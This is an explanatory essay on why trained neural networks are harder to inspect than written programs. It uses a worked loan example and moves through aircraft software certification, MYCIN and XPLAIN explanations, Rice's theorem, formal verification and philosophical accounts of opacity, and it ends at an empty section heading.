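# Why deep learning models are hard to question, and what it would mean to require an intelligible model

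## A written program and a trained network

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, from chatbots to software that reads medical scans. A deep learning model is a fixed arrangement of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers by working through examples. Anyone who has the model's file can read every number in it, but can learn little from them about why the model refused a loan or flagged a tumour. This is why people often call such models black boxes. Some ethicists, lawmakers and computer scientists have therefore asked for an intelligible model, meaning one whose own workings a person can follow.

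Traditional software seems to raise the problem less, because people wrote its steps. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of what philosophers have written on the subject, Beisbart and Räz (2022) write that the creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, whereas the creators of a machine learning system specify only how it will learn to make them.

### A loan rule in source code

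Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Suppose a lender, counting money in thousands, wants to refuse anyone with an income under 30 or debts over 10. The source code might read:

```
if income < 30:
    refuse("income under 30")
else if debt > 10:
    refuse("debt over 10")
else:
    approve()
```

An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 12 passes the first test and fails the second. The program refuses the application, and the reason is written in the line of code that produced the refusal. A clerk who has never programmed could find it, though long programs can also be hard to follow.

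The words "income" and "debt" are there for people, and the processor doesn't need them. In many programming languages, a tool called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, a long sequence of machine instructions, before the program runs. Most of the readable names can disappear in that translation, but the lender still has the source code and can check it when an applicant complains.

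### The same decision from learned numbers

Deep learning models are neural networks, so called because their design loosely follows the neurons of a brain. A very small one could take the same two inputs and decide the same loan:

```
h1 = max(0,  0.8·income − 1.1·debt − 5)
h2 = max(0, −0.3·income + 0.9·debt + 2)
score = 0.7·h1 − 1.2·h2
approve if score > 0
```

The numbers are invented for illustration. In a real network, training would have set all eight: 0.8, −1.1 and −5 in the first line; −0.3, 0.9 and 2 in the second; and 0.7 and −1.2 in the third. These learned numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters. (Specialists call the added constants, −5 and 2, biases, but training sets them too, and they count towards the total number of weights.) Once training has set its weights, a network is called a trained network.

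h1 and h2 are hidden units, so called because they sit between the inputs and the output. Each one multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Without this last step, the three lines of arithmetic would reduce to a single weighted sum of income and debt, and adding more hidden units would not help.

For the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 12, the first unit gives 32 − 13.2 − 5 = 13.8, and the second gives −12 + 10.8 + 2 = 0.8. The score is 0.7 × 13.8 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 8.7. Since this is above zero, the network approves the applicant the program refused, but no line of the calculation explains the approval in the way that "debt over 10" explained the refusal.

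The values 13.8 and 0.8 are activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one input. If the same applicant had debts of 10, the first unit would give 16, the second would give zero, and the score would be 11.2. The activations change from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Large networks stack many layers of such units, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns to detect all of these during training, without a programmer writing rules for them.

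### How training sets the weights

The review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares the weights to knobs on a machine. Training begins with the knobs poorly set. The computer runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and works out how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these results is called the gradient. The computer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with more examples.

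As an example of one correction, suppose the loan network's weights above are only a stage in training, and the lender's records include a past borrower with an income of 40 and debts of 12 who never repaid. The right answer for that record is "refuse", so a score of 8.7 is much too high. Raising the debt weight in the first unit from −1.1 to −1.09 would increase the score to 8.784, so that weight has to go down instead. The same calculation for each of the other weights shows which way to move it and how strongly it affects the score. If every weight then moves by a thousandth of its effect on the score, in the direction that lowers the score, 0.8 becomes 0.772, −1.1 becomes about −1.108, −0.3 becomes −0.252, and the remaining five shift as well. The score for this borrower drops to about 5.2.

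That is still an approval. The next record may pull some of the weights back the other way, and the final values are what remains after a very long series of such tugs. Nobody chose 0.772. A person chose the records, the measure of error and the size of the step, and the arithmetic did the rest. (The loan network keeps its original weights from here on.)

In ordinary software engineering, people start with a plan, write source code and compile it into a binary. With a neural network, they go straight from a training objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle" (Olah, 2023, in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*). Olah, a researcher who tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, compares the weights to the binary and the activations to a running program's state, the values it holds in memory at a given moment.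 Olah's earlier essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the network's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, to the machine that runs the binary.

A trained network is hard to question because it has no readable version to consult. A compiled program is also a mass of numbers that few people could read, but nobody thinks ordinary software mysterious for that reason, since somebody wrote its source code.

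### The size of current models

Eight weights fit on one line, but LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical deep learning system might have hundreds of millions. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the total at 2.8 trillion. The model activates about 104 billion of them at a time. A person reading one weight per second would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all. Such models are opaque partly because of their size.

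Figures for many other leading models are harder to get. About half of the 1,102 notable models in a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI have no estimate of the computation behind them, and many of those are among the newest. Our World in Data, which drew on the database in December 2026, gave its highest estimate to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion calculations. (A septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

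### What it means to question a system

People who want to question an automated decision may want to know different things, mainly what a part of the system does, why the system produced a particular output, what would have changed that output, or what the system was meant to do.

The first question is easy to answer for the loan program, because its second test refuses anyone whose debt is above 10. For the network, a true answer is that the weight −1.1 multiplies the debt and so lowers h1, but this only describes the arithmetic. Someone might interpret h1 as spare capacity to repay, since it grows with income and shrinks with debt, and h2 as financial strain, since it does the opposite. This interpretation is plausible with two hidden units, but it is the reader's own, and it already needs qualifying because h2 stays at zero for an applicant earning 40 until debts pass about 11.

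The program refused because 12 is more than 10, while the network approved because 8.7 is more than zero. The network got 8.7 by taking 9.66 from one unit and subtracting 0.96 from the other. This record is complete and accurate, but it doesn't explain why a person with these finances should count as a good risk, which the lender's manager would presumably like to know. In a large network, even the record stops being usable. Alan Fern, a computer scientist interviewed in about 2017 for Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, said that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that the result would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

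For the network, it is easier to answer what would have changed the output. With income held at 40, the decision changes to a refusal once debts exceed roughly 16.7. With debts held at 12, it changes once income falls below roughly 30.5. Anyone able to run the network could find both thresholds by trying different inputs, without looking at its weights. An applicant may care more about these thresholds than about anything inside the model. But each threshold applies only when the other input is fixed at the stated value, and the two together do not amount to a rule that the network follows.

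The fourth question is about intention, and here the two systems differ in kind. For the written program, somebody decided that debts over 10 were too much. That person can defend the limit or admit that it was a guess, and a colleague can check whether the code matches what the person intended. The lender can also say what the network as a whole was for, perhaps to predict which borrowers repay, but nobody intended its individual weights to have particular values. Nobody can say whether a debt weight of −1.1 is a mistake, because nobody meant it to be −1.1 rather than −1.3.

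These four are a working list. Beisbart and Räz suggest something similar, that interpretability is best understood as a grasp of the whole subject, including answers to several types of question, of which "why" questions are only one. They also point out that scientists who know all of a deep network's parameters still do not understand its dynamics, because the interactions between so many units are too complex to map onto features that people recognise. How much explanation is enough also depends on who is asking. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist also interviewed by Scientific American, observed that an elderly person needs to understand different things about a care robot than a safety tester or an accident investigator does.

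### The model, its training and the product around it

People use "the AI" loosely for several things, so it also matters which of them a question is about. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and over 80 policy and technical documents and found no consistent boundary between "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act similarly describes a model as an essential component of an AI system that needs additions, such as a user interface, to become a system. "Product" is a plainer word for what a customer uses. The training process, which is the work with data and corrections that made the model, is separate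 from both the model and the system.

For the loan, the model is the eight weights and the formulas that contain them. The training process used the lender's old records and the rule for correcting errors. The product might consist of a web page with a form, ordinary code that calculates annual income from payslips, and a letter to the applicant. If that code misreads a payslip, the applicant may get a wrong refusal even though the network's arithmetic was correct.

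The boundary between the network and the software around it is not always clear. The cutoff of zero appears above as part of the network, but a cautious lender could leave every weight unchanged and have the surrounding software require a score of at least 2. An applicant with an income of 32 and debts of 12 scores 1.34, and would get the loan under the first policy but not under the second. The explanation for that refusal would have to come from whoever raised the cutoff, because the network's weights are the same under both policies.

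Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same separation in a full-size model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier Kimi K3 after further training. The number of weights stayed at 2.8 trillion, but the model's score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The software around a model can also change its behaviour without changing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the quality of that model's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

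Courts and regulators have already had to deal with these distinctions. Sun and colleagues recount a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model inside it. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures to the product, but whatever the model's weights had absorbed from that data may have stayed in them.

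## What makes a traditional program inspectable, and where inspection fails

A court or regulator that questions ordinary software benefits from work the programmers did while writing it. They named its parts and, on careful projects, wrote down beforehand what the program had to do and recorded which lines of code met which requirement. Another engineer can run the program one step at a time and fix a fault by changing only a few lines. But a program can lack most of these advantages and still work well.

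### Names, steps and repairs

A name in a program describes what a value is supposed to be, but the computer doesn't check that the description is correct. If a programmer stores monthly repayments in a variable called "debt", the program will still run, but people who read it will misunderstand it.

To find where a calculation went wrong, a programmer can set a breakpoint, a marked line at which the program pauses, and look at the values in memory. If they are already wrong, the fault is earlier; otherwise, it is later. By halving the remaining steps with each pause, the programmer can find one bad step among a million in about 20 pauses. This works only if the programmer can tell at each pause whether the values are right, which requires readable names and some idea of what the program should be doing at that point.

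How easily a program can be repaired depends on how its programmers divided it up. If the rest of a payroll program needs only the correct tax from one function, a programmer can rewrite that function without changing anything else. Many programs aren't divided this cleanly. Dietterich (2016), in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, asks separately whether an engineer can find the cause of a failure, whether the engineer can fix it easily, and whether the fix will cause new failures.

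### Tracing requirements in aircraft software

Aircraft software shows what thorough tracing involves. Its developers generally follow DO-178C, a guideline that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart completed in 2011. Engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft first give each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells applicants to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counted 66 objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B. All 66 applied at Level A, and 28 applied at Level D.

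Regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely rare, which engineers take to mean about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm that rate with test flights. DO-178C instead requires evidence that the software correctly meets its requirements.

That evidence forms a chain. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, describes its links. The software team receives system requirements and refines them into high-level software requirements. At Level C and above, the team refines these into low-level requirements and writes the source code from those.

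Suppose the system must warn the crew about low fuel. A high-level requirement might be that a warning light comes on within two seconds of either wing tank falling below 500 kilograms. Low-level requirements would specify which sensor the software reads, how often, and what it does if the sensor fails. Each would link to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, perhaps with 499, 500 and 501 kilograms in the tank.

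An inspector can follow links from a requirement down to the code to see whether the team forgot to implement it, and from the code back up to the requirements to see whether the program does something nobody asked for. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own software projects, requires links in both directions, including links between requirements and the hazards they are meant to control.

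The links can contain mistakes, so the engineers also check them against the running program. They write tests from the requirements alone, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Suppose the fuel code contains a branch that switches the warning off during landing. If no requirement mentions the branch, the tests will probably not run it, and the engineers will see this in the measurements. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision that depends on "fuel low and engine running" needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Rushby points out that tests can meet this standard only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code.

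### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

An aircraft inspector works from documents, but users could question some programs while they ran. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge as rules. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the developers made all the rules from a library of 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template. The program could therefore translate any rule into English.

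MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity, then checked whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and the result in a "history tree".

In one consultation, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had not been caught in hospital, the rule treated this as strong evidence that the organism belonged to the enterobacteria, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moved up the tree of rules to the one that used this category to identify the organism. HOW moved down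 the tree to show how MYCIN had established a condition. For the oxygen finding, it cited another rule, and for the Gram stain it printed "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led there and showing what had prevented them from applying.

These explanations were faithful, meaning they matched the process that produced the output. MYCIN displayed the rules it had applied, so the developers didn't need a second method to guess how it had reached its conclusions.

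### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the rules

MYCIN could not, however, tell a doctor why a rule should be believed. William Clancey, one of its researchers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules rest on a deeper understanding of disease, which alone can justify them. The experts who supplied the rules had this understanding, but the rules did not include it.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a quantity, which a translation of the code could answer. Others did not understand the questions the program asked them. Still others wanted a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained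 that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

The program could not have given that kind of answer. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it multiplied the dose by 0.75, and its explanation repeated this step in English. The medical reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a fatal rhythm. The programmer needed to know this to write the step, but the computer could carry it out without that information. Swartout compared the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

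Swartout solved this by having another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with medical facts and general principles of treatment. One principle was that if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, the adviser should check for it and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched its facts, found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted, and wrote a step for each. When a user asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, the system could now trace the step back to the danger to the heart. But the developer supplied any numerical weights XPLAIN needed, so the size of a reduction could still depend on a number that somebody had typed in.

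DO-178C has a similar gap. Holloway and Graydon found that it often gives no reason why a given set of objectives should be enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale, and its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed about why.

Users may also ignore good explanations. Dietterich recalls that in the 1980s buyers of expert systems, programs like MYCIN that applied specialists' rules, insisted on an "Explanation Facility", but nobody used it. Dietterich suggests that people come to trust a system after very little experience with it. Dietterich made these remarks on a slide and gave no figures. People in Swartout's trials, by contrast, asked many questions when a person was there to answer them. Still, Dietterich's recollection suggests that buyers may value being able to question a system even if they seldom do so.

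### Programs that nobody understands

MYCIN's developers designed it to explain itself, but most programs have no such design, and some can't be understood even by their own programmers. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described how this happens in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Teams build large systems over many years, and by the time the systems come into use, most of the original programmers have moved on, and no person or small group understands the whole. Weizenbaum concluded that such systems make decisions by criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and that they only grow, because people dare not make substantial changes that could break everything.

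A year later the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked how programmers could keep humans in control. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, she wrote that programs should be "intelligible and explicit", without procedures "whose aim and effect are obscure". People wrote the AI programs of 1977 line by line, so the demand for intelligible AI began as a complaint about ordinary code, before deep learning became successful.

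Access to source code may not settle whether software caused an accident. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash in a Toyota Camry, the plaintiffs' software experts, who had access to the source code, testified that the code controlling the throttle had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can read and many parts can change. To learn why such a value is wrong, an inspector may have to check every line that could have altered it. The experts argued that software faults could have opened the throttle, and the jury found Toyota liable. NASA engineers, who also had the source code, had examined the same model's software for the US government. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for such incidents, though they could not rule one out.

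Even clear rules become hard to inspect in large numbers. MIRI asks whether a system with 100,000 logical rules would be any more transparent than a statistical model with 100,000 parts, and leaves the question open. It also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on genetic programming, a method in which a computer produces programs by repeatedly varying and selecting earlier ones. She says the resulting programs are often long and full of irrelevant pieces, and that it can be nearly impossible to work out by hand what the core of one does. Source code helps an inspector largely because an author organised it for a purpose, and nobody organised the code of these programs.

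### Rice's theorem

Inspection also has a mathematical limit, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for some property, and suppose that a program which never gives any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. To find out whether some other program M stops on an input x, we can write a new program that runs M on x, throws away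 the result, and then behaves exactly like Q. If M stops, the new program has the property because Q does. If M runs forever, the new program never gives an output, so it lacks the property. Running the checker on the new program would therefore always tell us whether M stops on x, which contradicts Turing's result.

The theorem rules out any method that works on all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. A reader can see at once that the loan program never approves an applicant with debts over 10. Automatic checkers can be completely reliable if they handle only restricted kinds of program, or if they may sometimes return "don't know". The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or its first thousand steps, because these are not about input and output alone.

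Rice's theorem also does little to explain why trained networks are opaque. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each pass, so it always finishes. On a computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, which someone could in principle check one by one, but there are too many to check in practice. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, there are about 10 to the power of 1,888 possible inputs.

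### What a proof leaves to the specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which people must first write in an exact logical language. For example, a function meant to remove the minus sign from a number returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The specification might require that the result is never negative. For ordinary whole numbers, the proof takes two short steps, one for each case.

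Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, so on a typical machine the absolute-value function returns it unchanged, still negative. An attempt to prove the function correct fails at this input if it accounts for the range. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

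But a proof covers only the properties written in the specification. A function that always returns zero also satisfies "never negative", so a proof checker would accept it. To exclude it, the specification must also require that the result is either x or −x.

According to MIRI's survey, engineers have applied these methods to flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and the cores of operating systems. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, including engineers from Airbus and Dassault Aviation, reports that both companies saved time on repeated work by replacing some tests with proofs. Projects seldom prove everything. In one much-cited example, formal techniques covered only about a tenth of CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. The AI researcher John Fox, quoted by MIRI, wrote in 1993 that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee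 the conditions and hazards of real use.

Aviation's record supports Fox. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is thin, because companies do not publish their internal data. Holloway and Graydon warn that following DO-178C may simply produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. When Rushby wrote, nobody had blamed software for a crash in passenger service. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the design let flight-control software act on a single sensor, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor was faulty.

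### What a trained network lacks

Nobody writes requirements for the individual weights in a trained network, so an inspector has nothing to trace a weight back to. A hospital can require the network to find 95% of the tumours in a set of test scans, and can check whether it does, but that requirement applies only to the network as a whole. The aviation test for unintended code also fails. In a simple network, a single input passes through every weight, as one applicant's figures did in the loan example, so one test would count as covering the whole network without showing whether it had any behaviour that nobody wanted.

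Swartout could recover the missing justification for a dose because somebody had once known it. Nobody chose a network's weights, so there is no such justification to recover. Researchers may later find a good description of what a hidden unit does, but they have to discover and test it rather than look it up.

An engineer can pause a neural network after any layer, record every activation and run the same input again. But without a specification for that layer, the engineer usually can't tell whether its activations are right, and so can't locate a fault by checking a middle layer and ruling out half the network at a time.

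Deep learning models are harder to repair than traditional programs, but the difference is one of degree. Anyone with the model's file can change a weight, but the change may affect the output for many inputs, most of them unrelated to the fault. The large systems Weizenbaum described were also dangerous to alter, although a patient team can reorganise a tangled program into separate parts.

Proof is also partly a matter of degree. A network's arithmetic is exact, so proofs about it are possible in principle, though the computation required rises steeply with the network's size. A team might prove that a slight change in the brightness of a scan never alters the network's diagnosis. To prove that the diagnosis is right, the team would need a formal definition of what a tumour looks like in pixels, and people usually train a network because nobody can write such a definition.

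## Kinds of opacity in deep learning, and what causes them

An applicant who is refused a loan may never learn why, because the lender keeps its formula secret. Another lender may publish its formula as computer code that the applicant can't read. A third may use a formula so large that its own engineers can't follow it. People call all three a "black box", but a court order to disclose a formula wouldn't make a very large one easier to follow.

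*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in systems like spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first two are deliberate secrecy and technical illiteracy. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts a great many quantities at once, and people, who reason about a few things at a time in terms that mean something to them. "Scale" is a convenient name for this mismatch, but Burrell means a difference in the style of reasoning as well as the amount.

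### Opaque to whom, and at what level

Humphreys (2009) gives the most cited general definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. A lender's secret formula is opaque to an applicant but may no longer be once the lender discloses it, whereas disclosure would not remove essential opacity.

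Relevance varies from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to mention. Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people want different things from a model and often share no standard for what they need to know about it.

Humphreys attributes the opacity of simulations to computations so fast and complex that nobody can reproduce them. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed doesn't make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Large programs are opaque because checking one by hand could take longer than a lifetime.

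Creel asks what skilled people can fail to know about a program, leaving secrecy and illiteracy aside. They may not know, for example, which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs. Creel calls this knowledge functional transparency. Even hand-written programs can lack functional transparency. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that programmers add because they work, without a theory that calls for them. Enough kludges can change what the whole model computes.

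Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rules. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors unknown to their field by running the same model through two standard software packages and comparing the results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of a program, on a particular machine with particular data. For instance, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. Creel argues that someone can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

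A machine learning system involves two algorithms, the one that learns and the one that learning produces. Engineers know the first well because they wrote it. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has proposed distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A model has inference-opacity if experts cannot say, on inspection, why the model in general gives a particular output for a particular input. It has training-opacity if they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its weights. The two kinds of explanation resemble two ways a doctor might justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

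### A secret score, a huge tree and a published language model

Suppose a lender adds up points for five answers on a form, approves anyone who reaches 60, and keeps the list of points as a trade secret. The score is completely opaque to the applicant but not at all to the staff, and disclosing the list would remove the applicant's opacity. Any expert who saw the list could explain every decision, so the score has no inference-opacity. If the staff chose the points themselves, there was also no training process that could be opaque.

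Now suppose another lender publishes a decision tree with about a million endpoints. A decision tree is a set of nested questions, like the loan program's two tests. If each question has two possible answers and the tree is balanced, each applicant answers only 20 questions, because doubling 20 times gives 1,048,576 endpoints. A refused applicant can therefore get a full and faithful reason in 20 lines. But nobody could read the tree and say what the lender's policy is, or whether it is harder on divorced people than on married ones.

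Creel warns against calling a model transparent because someone has traced a single path through it, such as that of the one input that produces an immediate error message. Under Søgaard's definition, which includes the words "in general", the tree also has inference-opacity. It need not have training-opacity, since the usual methods for growing a tree choose each question using counts over the whole set of records, and an expert can redo the count for any question.

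Publishing a language model's weights removes only one kind of opacity, secrecy, and the developer may still withhold the training data. Teaching the public to program would not help much, because programmers can't read the weights either. An engineer can record every activation on a given run, which largely provides run transparency. The model still lacks functional transparency, because nobody knows which rules the network has learned. Creel grants structural transparency, at least for smaller networks, because people can know how the code carries out the computation. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, counts structural transparency as missing too, because it is unclear how the spread of weights implements whatever the network has learned. By Søgaard's definitions, the model is opaque on both counts.

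### Adding one property at a time

Writers have attributed the opacity of deep learning to many of its properties. Networks are large, and they use continuous values where a program might use yes and no. They are nonlinear, meaning that equal changes in an input need not produce equal changes in the output. Nobody specifies what their hidden units represent, and training adjusts their weights bit by bit, in an order that affects the result. Søgaard asked which of these properties would be enough, alone, to make a model opaque.

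To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a deep network wouldn't settle the question, because the network may stay opaque for other reasons even if the property was one of the causes.

The two starting models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each clue by counting past cases. If 60% of past borrowers who repaid owned a home, against 20% of those who defaulted, home ownership triples the odds of repayment. The classifier multiplies this factor of three by the factors for its other clues. Anyone with the records and a calculator can reproduce the factors.

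Both models become opaque as they grow. Few people could hold a tree with thousands of nested questions in mind. Naive Bayes also becomes hard to follow, even though each clue has its own factor that a reader can examine separately. Søgaard gives the example of film reviews. If a review has eight positive words and four negative ones, a reader can understand that the eight outweighed the four. In a very long text, thousands of small factors favor each side, and no short list of them decides the result. This is inference-opacity without training-opacity, because each factor still comes from a count.

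Continuity does not explain why deep learning models are opaque, since naive Bayes also uses continuous probabilities and people find small examples of it easy to read. Nonlinearity does not explain it either, since small decision trees are nonlinear and also easy to read. The nonlinearity in the loan network comes from a step that replaces negative results with zero, much like a simple tax that charges nothing below a threshold and a fixed share of anything above it.

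Hidden variables without an assigned meaning are also common outside deep learning. Physicists multiply density by volume to get mass, then multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and the intermediate step of computing mass makes the calculation easier to follow. Statistical methods that sort customers into groups produce categories nobody named beforehand, and small examples of these methods count as transparent. When a hidden variable combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, Søgaard attributes the difficulty to the number of inputs.

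Training that depends on the order of the examples can make even a tiny model opaque. Take a model with a single weight that starts at zero and moves halfway towards each answer it sees. If the answers are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and back to 0.25. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.5. A method that averaged the answers would give 0.5 either way. Someone who has the model and the data, but not the order, can't say how the data produced even this one weight. Real training involves far more examples, often repeated, and the result also depends on the random starting values.

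A record of the training would remedy this, but for a large network it would be enormous. Learning bit by bit isn't a problem if the method guarantees the same result whatever order the data comes in, as one old algorithm for growing decision trees does.

Training order does not affect inference-opacity. Søgaard argues that randomly drawn starting weights could match those of a fully trained network, however unlikely that is. The two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to read, even though one had never seen any data. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and that order-dependent training is sufficient for training-opacity unless the method guarantees a single result.

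### The loan network as one rule

The loan network is small, so by this account it ought to be readable. It combined 0.8·income − 1.1·debt − 5 and −0.3·income + 0.9·debt + 2, each cut off at zero, with weights of 0.7 and −1.2. Where both hidden units are active, ordinary algebra merges the three lines into one:

```
both units active:   score = 0.92·income − 1.85·debt − 5.9
only h1 active:      score = 0.56·income − 0.77·debt − 3.5
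```

Where only h1 is active, the score is 0.7 times a positive number, so the network always approves. Where h1 is inactive, the score cannot exceed zero, so the network always refuses. Together, these cases give a simple rule for every applicant whose debts are zero or more: approve if income exceeds about twice the debt plus 6.4. This rule gives the same two thresholds found earlier by trying different inputs.

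A clerk could apply that rule, and a manager could dispute it. This is good evidence for Søgaard's view, because the network is continuous and nonlinear and has hidden units that nobody defined, yet a page of algebra makes it understandable. The algebra does not show how the lender's records led to those eight numbers, so any training-opacity remains. The algebra also simplifies only the decision. If the lender sets interest rates from the score, it needs both formulas, because an extra thousand of debt lowers an applicant's score by 1.85 points under one and 0.77 under the other.

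The trick stops working quickly as the network grows. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given applicant, and each pattern of on and off has its own formula. With 20 units and 20 inputs there can be 2^20 patterns, which is again 1,048,576. The network would have only 440 learned numbers: 400 weights on the inputs, 20 added constants and 20 weights on the way to the score. (With just two inputs, 20 units could produce at most 211 patterns, because 20 straight lines cut a plane into no more than 211 pieces.)

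The most obvious objection to Søgaard's method is that deep networks are opaque because they have all these properties together. Søgaard answers that some deep networks lack one or more of them. Other methods, such as forests of decision trees that grow as data arrives, are large, order-dependent and full of undefined variables, yet small versions are still readable. This answer is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't address the combined effect of size and nonlinearity. A plain weighted sum with 440 weights has one formula, and a reader can sort the weights to see which matter most. A network with 440 weights can have over a million formulas, and a weight that matters in one may have no effect in another.

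Søgaard could reply that such a network can be rewritten as a huge decision tree. That reply supports the claim about size if "size" means the length of the plainest equivalent description rather than the number of weights, but nonlinearity is what makes that description so much longer than the list of weights. Søgaard doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model has it. A 440-weight network is a reasonable place to start testing what "small" means. In practice, the million patterns are an upper limit, since a lender with 10,000 customers can't encounter more than 10,000 of them.

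### Parts that stand for nothing in particular

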